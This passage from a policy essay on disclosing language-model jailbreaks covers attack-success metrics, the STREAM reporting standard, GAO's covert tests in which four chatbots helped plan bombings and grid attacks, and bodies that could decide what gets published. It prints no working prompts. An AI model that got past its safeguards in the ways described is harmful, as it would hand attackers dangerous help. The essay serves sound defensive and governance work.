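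### Whether the examples have to be public

The 2024 method does not depend on publication. The defender needs a working prompt, which Peng and colleagues suggest getting through responsible disclosure, bug bounties and the developer's own monitoring, all of which can be private.

The developer may not need the most dangerous parts of the report. The classifier in the experiment checked only prompts, so training it did not require the harmful answers. The harmful requests used in training also differed from those used in testing, which means the classifier learned to recognise a strategy whatever the attacker was asking for. A tester could perhaps send the developer a version of the jailbreak that asks for something fairly mild. Somebody would first have to check that this works for weapons classifiers, because the requests in the experiment all came from one general list of harmful behaviour.

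A description of the mechanism might also help, since the language model began by summarising each strategy in words. But all the experiments started from at least one working prompt, so they don't show how well a developer would do with level 4 alone.

The case for public examples is stronger when the reader is a small company or an academic. A small company may host an open-weight model without belonging to any group whose members share jailbreaks, and academics need attacks to test new defences against. Peng and colleagues released their whole benchmark for that purpose, including the attacks. This revealed little, because all six strategies had already been published. Defence researchers can do a lot with old attacks like these while testers send new ones to developers, but a defence that looks strong against old jailbreaks may still fail against newer ones.

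Attackers can generate variations too. A published prompt is more dangerous than it looks if the developer blocks only that wording, because anyone with a language model that will rewrite the prompt may be able to produce versions that still work.

### What it takes to check a claim

Defenders want to stop an attack, while other readers want to check whether a report is true. Checking requires some very sensitive material, but only a few people need to see it.

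For a hosted model, an independent laboratory should repeat the attack during the embargo, before the developer changes the model, and have an expert read the answers. The tester could then publish a sentence such as "A second team repeated the attack on 9 March and got answers to 17 of the 20 requests."

If the report explains how the tester counted, every reader can check whether the counting was fair. That explanation need not contain dangerous material.

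### What a success rate leaves out

Heron answered 18 of 20 requests, so the tester could announce a success rate of 90%. Suppose that the tester had tried each request up to 50 times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a *p* = 4.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* = 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.955⁵⁰, or about 90%. An honest tester could report either 4.5% or 90% for the same attack. Real attempts are rarely independent, since an attacker learns from failures and the developer may ban the account, but the number of attempts still greatly affects the result.

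Now suppose the tester had counted every answer that was not a refusal. Chemists who read the 18 answers found that only 7 were accurate and detailed enough to help anyone. A model anybody could download gave equally useful answers to 6 of the 20 requests without a jailbreak.

| What the tester reports about Heron | Figure |
|---|---|
| Requests answered within 50 attempts | 90% |
| Chance that one attempt works | About 4.5% |
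| Requests with a useful answer | 35% |
| Useful answers beyond the freely available model's total | 5 percentage points |

A government that saw only the first row might demand that the developer withdraw the model, but one that saw the last row probably would not. The 90% figure would still matter to an engineer because it shows that the safeguards fail against a persistent attacker.

Differences of this kind occur in real research. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) used eight automatic methods to score the same 1,040 responses, which two older open-weight models had given to a known attack. A researcher who read all the responses judged that the attack had succeeded 4.2% of the time on one model and 5.0% on the other. The automatic methods gave figures from 1.9% to 7.7%.

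Two of the methods gave opposite results on which model was weaker, though only one of the differences was statistically significant. The method that found the significant difference had counted many refusals as successes, mostly refusals of requests about bombs or other weapons, apparently because of the mention of bombs. Another method rated each answer from 1 to 5. Its success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did.

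These differences are small in absolute terms, and the comparison rests on one person's reading. But readers often can't tell which rule a paper used or why. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or relied on the scoring software.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for this kind of information, written by researchers at METR, SecureBio, the think tank GovAI and elsewhere. It sets out what an AI company should disclose about chemical and biological tests in the report that accompanies a new model. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and nonprofits, and arrived at 28 criteria in six groups.

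| Group | Examples of what the company should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which kind of attacker and ability the test concerns; what score would be worrying; a sample question and answer |
| Test design and scoring | The number of questions; who wrote the answer key; how far the graders agreed |
| Getting the model's best performance | The exact version tested; which safeguards were on; how the testers prompted it |
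| Model performance | Average or best scores; margins of error; the number of runs |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, or another comparison |
| Interpretation | What would have changed the conclusion; any notable disagreements; the time allowed for review before release |

A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. For example, if the company used only part of a longer test, stating the number of questions earns half a point. To get the full point, the company must also explain how it chose that part.

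STREAM also asks companies to say whether they chose their thresholds before or after seeing the results. In one invented example, a company registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. Readers can then see that the company did not move the threshold to suit the score.

Very little on the list would help an attacker, except perhaps the sample question. Companies may therefore black out large parts of that question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task was. The standard's own example hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but gives the approximate length of the missing text and the question's difficulty, which was about average for the test.

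A company can withhold information required for a criterion because it is sensitive and still get credit if it gives the information to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement about it in the report. This is a small version of managed access, with a single vetted reader whose conclusion is public.

The exception is broader than it needs to be. It covers commercial secrets as well as dangerous ones, because McCaslin and colleagues did not want to make companies publish anything that would "reveal proprietary methods". The value of the statement also depends on who gives it and how much they saw. And a company can get full marks for clearly describing a bad test, because STREAM grades only the reporting.

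*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three company reports from spring 2025 with the standard. It notes that several developers already give many details to selected outside organisations, but argues that more public detail would let a wider range of experts improve the tests. Vetted readers can confirm that a company followed its method, but publishing the details also gives experts the company doesn't know a chance to notice that the method itself was wrong.

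STREAM covers fixed sets of questions and cautions that it is not sufficient for red-teaming. One of its criteria asks testers to describe how they prompted the model, which is harmless and informative in an ordinary test but would reveal the attack in a jailbreak report. A red-team version could have testers report the number of attempts, their skill and the time they spent, and show the prompting only to the independent reader.

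### The covert tests of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, announced that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all helped its investigators plan terrorist attacks. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, two of the platforms gave information for a bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours. Mascaro (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, that Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the study, promised hearings in January.

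GAO published the finding and its severity but described the method only as "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO's Kevin Walsh explained that the report left out the prompts and the "recipes" for safety reasons. GAO also did not disclose which platform had produced which plan. The companies could get the findings if they asked, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

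The investigators checked the answers more thoroughly than many jailbreak researchers do, consulting a bomb squad commander and an expert from the electricity industry. In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full report, Brinsa (2026) adds that they visited suggested locations and looked for the suggested materials in shops, though they could not verify every step. The public therefore has good reason to believe that the platforms gave out dangerous information, but it is much harder to say how large the danger is.

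GAO tested each platform only once, in one randomly chosen scenario, and Brinsa reports that investigators could keep trying for up to 24 working hours. Four successes out of four show that determined people could get past the safeguards, but not how often an ordinary attempt would work or which platform is safest. GAO was probably right not to name the platforms beside their results, since readers would have treated four single tests as a ranking.

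The result also depends on how the test is scored. OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three, or less than 1%, fell short of its current policies. GAO scored the conversation as a whole and recorded a success. Both could be right, because an attacker needs only a few bad answers, or can assemble a plan from answers that look acceptable one at a time. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and outsiders can't repeat its count without the conversations.

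The largest gap is the lack of a baseline without AI. GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" and says that the platforms turned it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months, so the claim about uplift rests on the time saved. But all four tests used AI, so GAO did not measure how long similar investigators would have needed with a search engine. The comparison may come from expert judgement and may be correct. But the 2025 laboratory trial of AI and novices, which had a control group, had a much less dramatic main result than many experts had predicted.

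The investigators may not have been typical users either. They posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI, but Brinsa reports that they started with prompts from government, nonprofit and academic research and improvised when those failed. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

The results may also have been out of date by publication, because GAO ran the tests in the spring and all four companies said they had improved their products since. Brinsa objects that such promises are no substitute for running the tests again. GAO could have rerun them shortly before publication to show Congress whether the problem still existed. It could also have included a control group using only a search engine, which would have given the claim about speed some support, and neither step would have required printing a prompt.

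Some of the published detail was less useful. ABC News repeated parts of the planning advice the platforms had given. Such details make a story more vivid but don't help readers judge how often the safeguards fail or how much the AI contributed.

Even without the comparisons, the announcement led within a day to a promise of hearings, which suggests that testers can get politicians' attention without publishing an attack. But the senators will need those comparisons before they can decide what to require of the companies.

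### Cheap details and contested ones

Several details cost little to publish and tell attackers almost nothing they can use:

- the date of the test, the model's exact version and the safeguards that were active
- the number of requests, and of attempts at each
- the scoring rule, and how well the graders agreed
- the result without the jailbreak, and the result from other available tools
- when the developer learned of the flaw, and whether anybody has confirmed the fix
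- who else has seen the evidence, and what the tester left out and why

A tester who withholds the prompt should take special care to include these details, because readers have little else to judge the report by. Only the model's name might need to be withheld at first, if the flaw is serious and the developer is still working on it.

Testers disagree about whether to publish scoring instructions. Wan and colleagues want papers to include the exact prompt given to an AI judge and the score that counts as a success, whereas MLCommons keeps both secret for its benchmark. Publishing them carries little risk for a one-off study of old models. The risk is greater for a benchmark that companies use to advertise their products, because developers could train their models to satisfy the judge. The benchmark's operators can instead publish how often the judge agrees with human experts, which is what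 most readers want to know.

Redacted examples of harmful answers are contested because it is hard to remove enough detail. A heavily redacted answer may show only that the model wrote something long, while a lightly redacted one may let an expert fill in the rest. An independent expert's description of how accurate the answer is will usually be more informative than either.

The class of attack is worth publishing when it covers many possible methods, unless its name alone would tell readers how to carry out the attack. Rival developers gain the most from this information because they can test their own models without waiting for someone to contact them.

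A jailbreak's mechanism is the hardest detail to handle, because researchers need it to look for defences that last longer than a patch, but a skilled attacker can use it to rebuild the jailbreak. The 2024 experiment weakens one argument for publishing the mechanism immediately, because a developer with a single private example can block much of that class of jailbreaks without any public explanation. Researchers rarely need the mechanism urgently, so for a hosted model, publication can usually wait until the affected developers have tested their fixes.

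## Who should decide what is published

The person who finds a jailbreak usually decides how much of it to publish, unless a contract lets the developer decide. Both are poor judges of some questions. The tester knows how the attack works but may not know whether the model's answers would help anyone build a weapon, and the developer has a reputation to protect. Biologists and computer security researchers have tried involving other people in such decisions, with mixed results.

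### Seven possible decision-makers

| Decision-maker | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Power over publication | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tester | The attack in detail, but often little about weapons | Credit, bounties, publicity | Can publish at any time unless a contract forbids it | Almost nobody, if pseudonymous |
| Journal or conference | Research methods | Wants striking papers | Can reject a paper, but its authors can post it elsewhere | Its research community |
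| Developer | Its safeguards, and how people use the model | Sales, reputation, liability | Contracts, and control over access | Shareholders, courts, some regulators |
| Independent evaluator | Attacks on many companies' models | Needs developers to keep granting access | Can publish within its contracts | Its board and funders |
| Advisory board | Whatever its members know between them | Depends on who appoints it | None of its own | Whoever appoints it |
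| Government agency | Classified intelligence about attackers | May want to exploit flaws or avoid embarrassment | Laws and licences | Legislature and courts |
| Clearinghouse | Reports from many testers on many models | Depends on who pays for it | Whatever its members agree to | Its members, unless its rules go further |

The developer is the hardest case because it has the best information but also the most to lose. It can see how often people try an attack and whether a fix is working. A good arrangement would require the developer to share that information but leave the decision to someone else.

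Only a government can stop someone from publishing if they haven't signed an agreement restricting it. The government may have its own interest in keeping a flaw secret, which is a reason to involve the courts.

### The unilateralist's curse

Leaving the decision to each tester causes trouble even if all of them are careful and honest. Suppose that ten groups have the same jailbreak, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is

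1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement of the common good. The most optimistic member then effectively decides for the group. Similarly, the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth.

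In this model, an action has a true value and each person estimates it with a random error. If the true value is negative, a person goes ahead only when the error is large enough to make the estimate positive. If the chance of that is *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* people goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16%, and with only four people the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

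One possible example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all kept it secret. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether publishing it did more harm than good.

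For jailbreaks, the 65% figure may be too pessimistic. Testers read the same forums and often reason alike, so their errors are not fully independent. If all ten groups always made the same mistake, the figure would be only 10%. And if ten groups have found a jailbreak separately, attackers may well have found it too, so publishing it adds less risk. But ten people can also have a jailbreak because one tester sent them all the same confidential report. In that case, the number of people who have it doesn't show that it is easy to discover, and any of them could still release it.

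The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can. Suppose a report is safe to publish, but a developer, an evaluator's lawyers, a government agency and a conference must all approve it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Giving more reviewers a veto reduces the risk of publishing a dangerous report, but also makes it more likely that a useful one will be blocked.

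### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. They call this the principle of conformity and suggest several ways to follow it.

People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, though this is awkward when they disagree about whether to share the information at all. They can also demand a larger margin of safety. In one version of the model, if only one person can act, they should do so when they estimate the value to be above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54. If four can, each should wait for an estimate above 1, which is as large as the typical error.

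Or people can keep their own opinions and let the group decide, for example by voting. In a majority vote, the ten groups would wrongly approve publication only if at least six made the same mistake. If their errors were independent, the chance of that would be about 0.015%.

Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, greatly reduces the losses in the model. A body that decides which jailbreaks to publish therefore doesn't have to be wiser than the testers to be useful, because it replaces ten chances to make the mistake with one. But the model assumes that people are as likely to be too cautious as too bold. A developer probably errs towards secrecy about its own product, which makes it a bad choice to decide.

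A tester working alone usually can't hold a vote on whether to publish a jailbreak, but can imagine how one would go. Before posting the jailbreak on X, the tester could consider how many other people probably have it and why none of them has posted it. Their silence is only weak evidence that they think publication is dangerous, because some of them may have signed non-disclosure agreements.

Deferring to others can also suppress things the public ought to know. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most others with access to the documents presumably opposed a leak, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed the principle. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle, since dissidents and mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist’s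 “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, cites that concession to argue against the principle.

They answer that people may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures. They also suggest that the real or imagined vote could include people who cannot act themselves, such as those the decision will affect. Many outsiders might have voted for Ellsberg's leak.

Widening the vote is the better answer, and it leads to different rules for different parts of a jailbreak report. Most people would probably want to know that a popular model's safeguards against chemical weapons had failed, but few would vote to print the prompt. So a tester should be free to announce a failure and its severity even if everyone else who knows about it objects, but should not release working material without others' agreement. An announcement may attract attackers, but wrongly announcing a failure usually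 does far less damage than wrongly releasing a working prompt.

### What conferences require of attack papers

The table compares USENIX's rules for its 2026 security conference, which accepts papers on jailbreaks, with its rules for 2027 and the 2026 rules of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

| | USENIX Security 2026 | USENIX Security 2027 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | Required | Encouraged | Required checklist that covers ethics |
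| Telling the developer | Before submission, unless the authors can justify waiting | No separate rule; authors should consult the 2026 guidelines | Authors should follow the system owner's procedures |
| Code and data | Share them or explain why not | Share them or explain why not; reviewers may see material that stays private | Enough information to reproduce the results |
| Ethical objections | Can lead to rejection | Can lead to rejection | Ethics reviewers advise; the main committee decides |

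USENIX's 2026 disclosure rule is better than NeurIPS's, which depends on the system owner having fair procedures. Several large developers have no such procedures for jailbreaks, and Anthropic could veto a paper on any jailbreak reported to its programme on weapons risks. USENIX let authors argue for a different timeline if it would serve the public better, and required them to say whom they had told about the flaw and what had happened since. For widespread flaws, it suggested contacting a coordinator such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It also warned authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish.

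NeurIPS expects authors both to prevent misuse and to make their results reproducible, and its code of ethics does not rank the two. The USENIX rules for 2027 handle this conflict more neatly by letting authors show reviewers, in confidence, code that is too risky to release. At least one person outside the team can then examine the evidence, although a busy reviewer may not run the attack.

Ethics review at NeurIPS is fairly gentle. According to a call for volunteers (NeurIPS, 2026), ethics reviewers mostly see papers that the main reviewers have flagged, and they recommend changes. The committee has rejected papers for gross violations of the ethics code only in rare cases, and it then invited the authors to revise and resubmit. The conference can also revoke a paper's publication status later, but that would do little about an attack people had already copied.

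*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues) examines 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and draws on interviews with 20 researchers. The conferences' ethics rules differed and often changed from year to year. When USENIX first made ethics sections compulsory, in 2025, it rejected more than 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. The rejection rate therefore reflects how well authors followed instructions more than how dangerous their papers were. Some interviewees warned that heavy rules would encourage people to have a language model write the section.

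The conferences' ethics rules show signs of converging. The 2026 paper template for ACM CCS, another of the four, refers authors to USENIX's 2026 ethics policy, and Financial Cryptography and Data Security's *Ethics and Etiquette* adapts its rules from those of IEEE S&P, also one of the four. But USENIX has now relaxed its requirement for an ethics section, so the rules may diverge again.

Conferences can't keep an attack secret. USENIX lets authors post their papers online during review, and many jailbreakers never submit to a conference. Organisers can still have a lot of influence over academic papers by checking that the authors warned the developer and by accepting a good reason for leaving the prompts out. The most useful change would be to make clear that leaving them out for a good reason will not lower a paper's score.

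### Would an AI version of the NSABB work?

The NSABB could only advise, and its votes on H5N1 mattered because the journals, the scientists and the US government were willing to wait for them. The government also had influence because it had paid for the research. But according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier later said he "would not be silenced by the Americans anymore" and continued his studies with European Union money. A funder loses this influence once the scientist finds another funder, and a jailbreaker working at home may never have had a funder.

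An AI board could gain some influence through contracts. Conferences and evaluators could agree in advance to follow its advice, and developers could write into their bounty terms that testers may publish whatever the board approves. Testers would have a reason to use the board if it gave them permission that a developer might refuse. The board would still have no influence over people like Pliny the Liberator, who object to keeping the data closed.

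Late review would do less damage in AI than it did in biology. Fouchier's team created a dangerous virus that might never have existed otherwise, whereas a jailbreak exploits a weakness the model already had. Reviewing red-team projects before they start could even be harmful if it discouraged people from looking for weaknesses. Slow review would be a greater problem. The NSABB took about three months to go from its first recommendation to its second, and in that time a company might have fixed a jailbreak and released a new model. An AI board would need a few members on call who could give a provisional answer within days.

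The board would also need a wider range of members than a panel of AI researchers. It needs someone who understands how the attack works, and a chemist, biologist or security specialist to judge the answers. People who have built safeguards could say whether a description of the mechanism reveals too much. Bostrom and colleagues argue for counting those affected, which is a reason to include members from outside the industry who could speak for users and the public. The board should also question whoever carried out the attack, which the NSABB failed to do with the H5N1 laboratory staff.

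National borders would be the hardest problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national law, the unilateralist's curse reappears among countries, because the country with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to allow it. A jailbreak that a US board had withheld could appear on a server in another country and work just as well. An international board would take years to set up, and some governments would refuse to join. The government AI institutes that already work together could take a more modest step by agreeing on which kinds of material to withhold and recognising one another's decisions.

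An AI board would be a poor way to process every jailbreak. It would be more useful for writing general rules and deciding hard cases, such as a mechanism that researchers badly want to study and nobody knows how to fix.

### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a body for the routine work. It would do four things:

1. Accept reports all year from users and outside researchers, after checking who they are.
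2. Grade every report against a single standard, with outside specialists to confirm that dangerous answers really are dangerous.
3. Tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo with a time limit.
4. Help the tester publish when the embargo ends, pay a bounty, and release statistics on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

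A clearinghouse would remove much of the unilateralist's curse for testers who used it. If ten groups sent in the same jailbreak, the clearinghouse would notice that they matched and decide once what to publish. Unlike any single tester, it would also know how many people had found the jailbreak independently, which is good evidence of how easily an attacker could find it.

The clearinghouse's independence is less certain, because the developers would fund the bounties and help write the grading standard. Their advice would be valuable, but a clearinghouse that depended on their money might hesitate to publish statistics that embarrassed them. Fixed fees paid several years in advance would help, as would grants from governments or charities.

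Checking identities would probably deter some of the best jailbreakers, who are pseudonymous. The clearinghouse has good reasons to identify the people it pays and the people it lets see others' reports, but much less reason to identify someone who only wants to report a flaw. It could therefore accept anonymous reports and require identification for everything else.

The clearinghouse could limit the damage from a theft by deleting the exact prompts once the developers have tested their fixes, and keeping only the statistics and a cryptographic commitment to the prompts.

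### Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that volunteered. In July the White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle, a joint effort of the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War.

Gold Eagle does a different job from the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers "software vulnerabilities" and does not mention jailbreaks. AI models are now finding flaws in ordinary software faster than people can repair them, and Gold Eagle is meant to confirm these flaws, remove duplicates and get patches to the organisations that need them most urgently. A prompt that makes a chatbot explain a chemical weapon would not obviously qualify. After the Fable 5 suspension,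 Anthropic promised to take part in Gold Eagle and to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks.

Gold Eagle's first months show what a jailbreak clearinghouse would need to settle early. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them. At the launch, the government had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Experts interviewed in August for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the government's promises were overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

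Companies also want to know whether sharing information could get them sued. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, warned that the main law protecting them would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. Developers who already fear that a jailbreak report could be used as evidence of negligence would be reluctant to join a clearinghouse without lasting legal protection.

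The government could extend Gold Eagle to jailbreaks. Its agencies already work with AI developers and have classified knowledge about attackers that no charity could match. But testers might not trust the government, because the same order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. An honest tester who hasn't broken into any computers should have little to fear, but a pseudonymous one may not want to take the risk.

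An independent clearinghouse that sends reports to the government would be better than one inside the government, but it would need to send them through the right channel. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* carries a notice that, after 17 November 2026, anyone who wants CISA to act on a flaw must report it through CISA's new platform. After that date, a tester who reports only to CERT/CC cannot assume that CISA will take up the case.

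### Dividing up the decisions

No single body is suited to make all the decisions in a jailbreak case. Dividing them as described below would use each body's knowledge while limiting the effect of its conflicts of interest.

| Decision | Who should make it |
|---|---|
| Whether to announce that safeguards failed, and how badly | The tester |
| How severe the jailbreak is | The clearinghouse, with outside specialists |
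| How long the embargo lasts | The clearinghouse, after hearing from the developers |
| Whether to release the prompt or mechanism after a fix | The clearinghouse, or the board in hard cases |
| Whether to withhold weapons information permanently | The board, with advice from government specialists |
| Which trade secrets to remove from a report | The developer proposes, and somebody independent checks |
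| What an academic paper must include | The conference |
| Whether to forbid publication by law | The government, subject to a court |

Independent evaluators could make most of the tester's decisions well, because they have published policies and a reputation to lose. Until a clearinghouse exists, they are also the best choice to grade other testers' reports, as long as they have no contract with the developer involved.

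The tester's right to announce a failure matters most, because it limits the damage if everybody else is too secretive. Developers would have to change their non-disclosure agreements to allow it.

### Appeals

Publication decisions need an appeal process, as severity grades do, and it should be open to others besides the tester. A developer should be able to appeal if it thinks the clearinghouse is about to release something dangerous. A public member of the board should be able to appeal on behalf of readers, because the tester and the developer may both be content with secrecy, for instance after a generous bounty.

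A panel of people who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal within a fixed time, such as two weeks. The prompt should stay private in the meantime, but the announcement of the failure should go ahead. If the panel misses its deadline, an ordinary jailbreak should become public and weapons information should stay withheld, because without a default either side could win by delaying.

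The panel should publish its reasons as fully as it safely can, so that its members, unlike the NSABB's, can correct inaccurate accounts of their work. It should also report how many findings it has withheld and for how long, so that outsiders can see whether it has become too cautious.

A government that forbids publication should have to defend the ban in court. The June order would not help a tester challenge a ban, because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States. The law should also let people challenge a restriction after they have complied with it, so that courts can settle questions like the one the Dutch appeal court left open in Fouchier's case.
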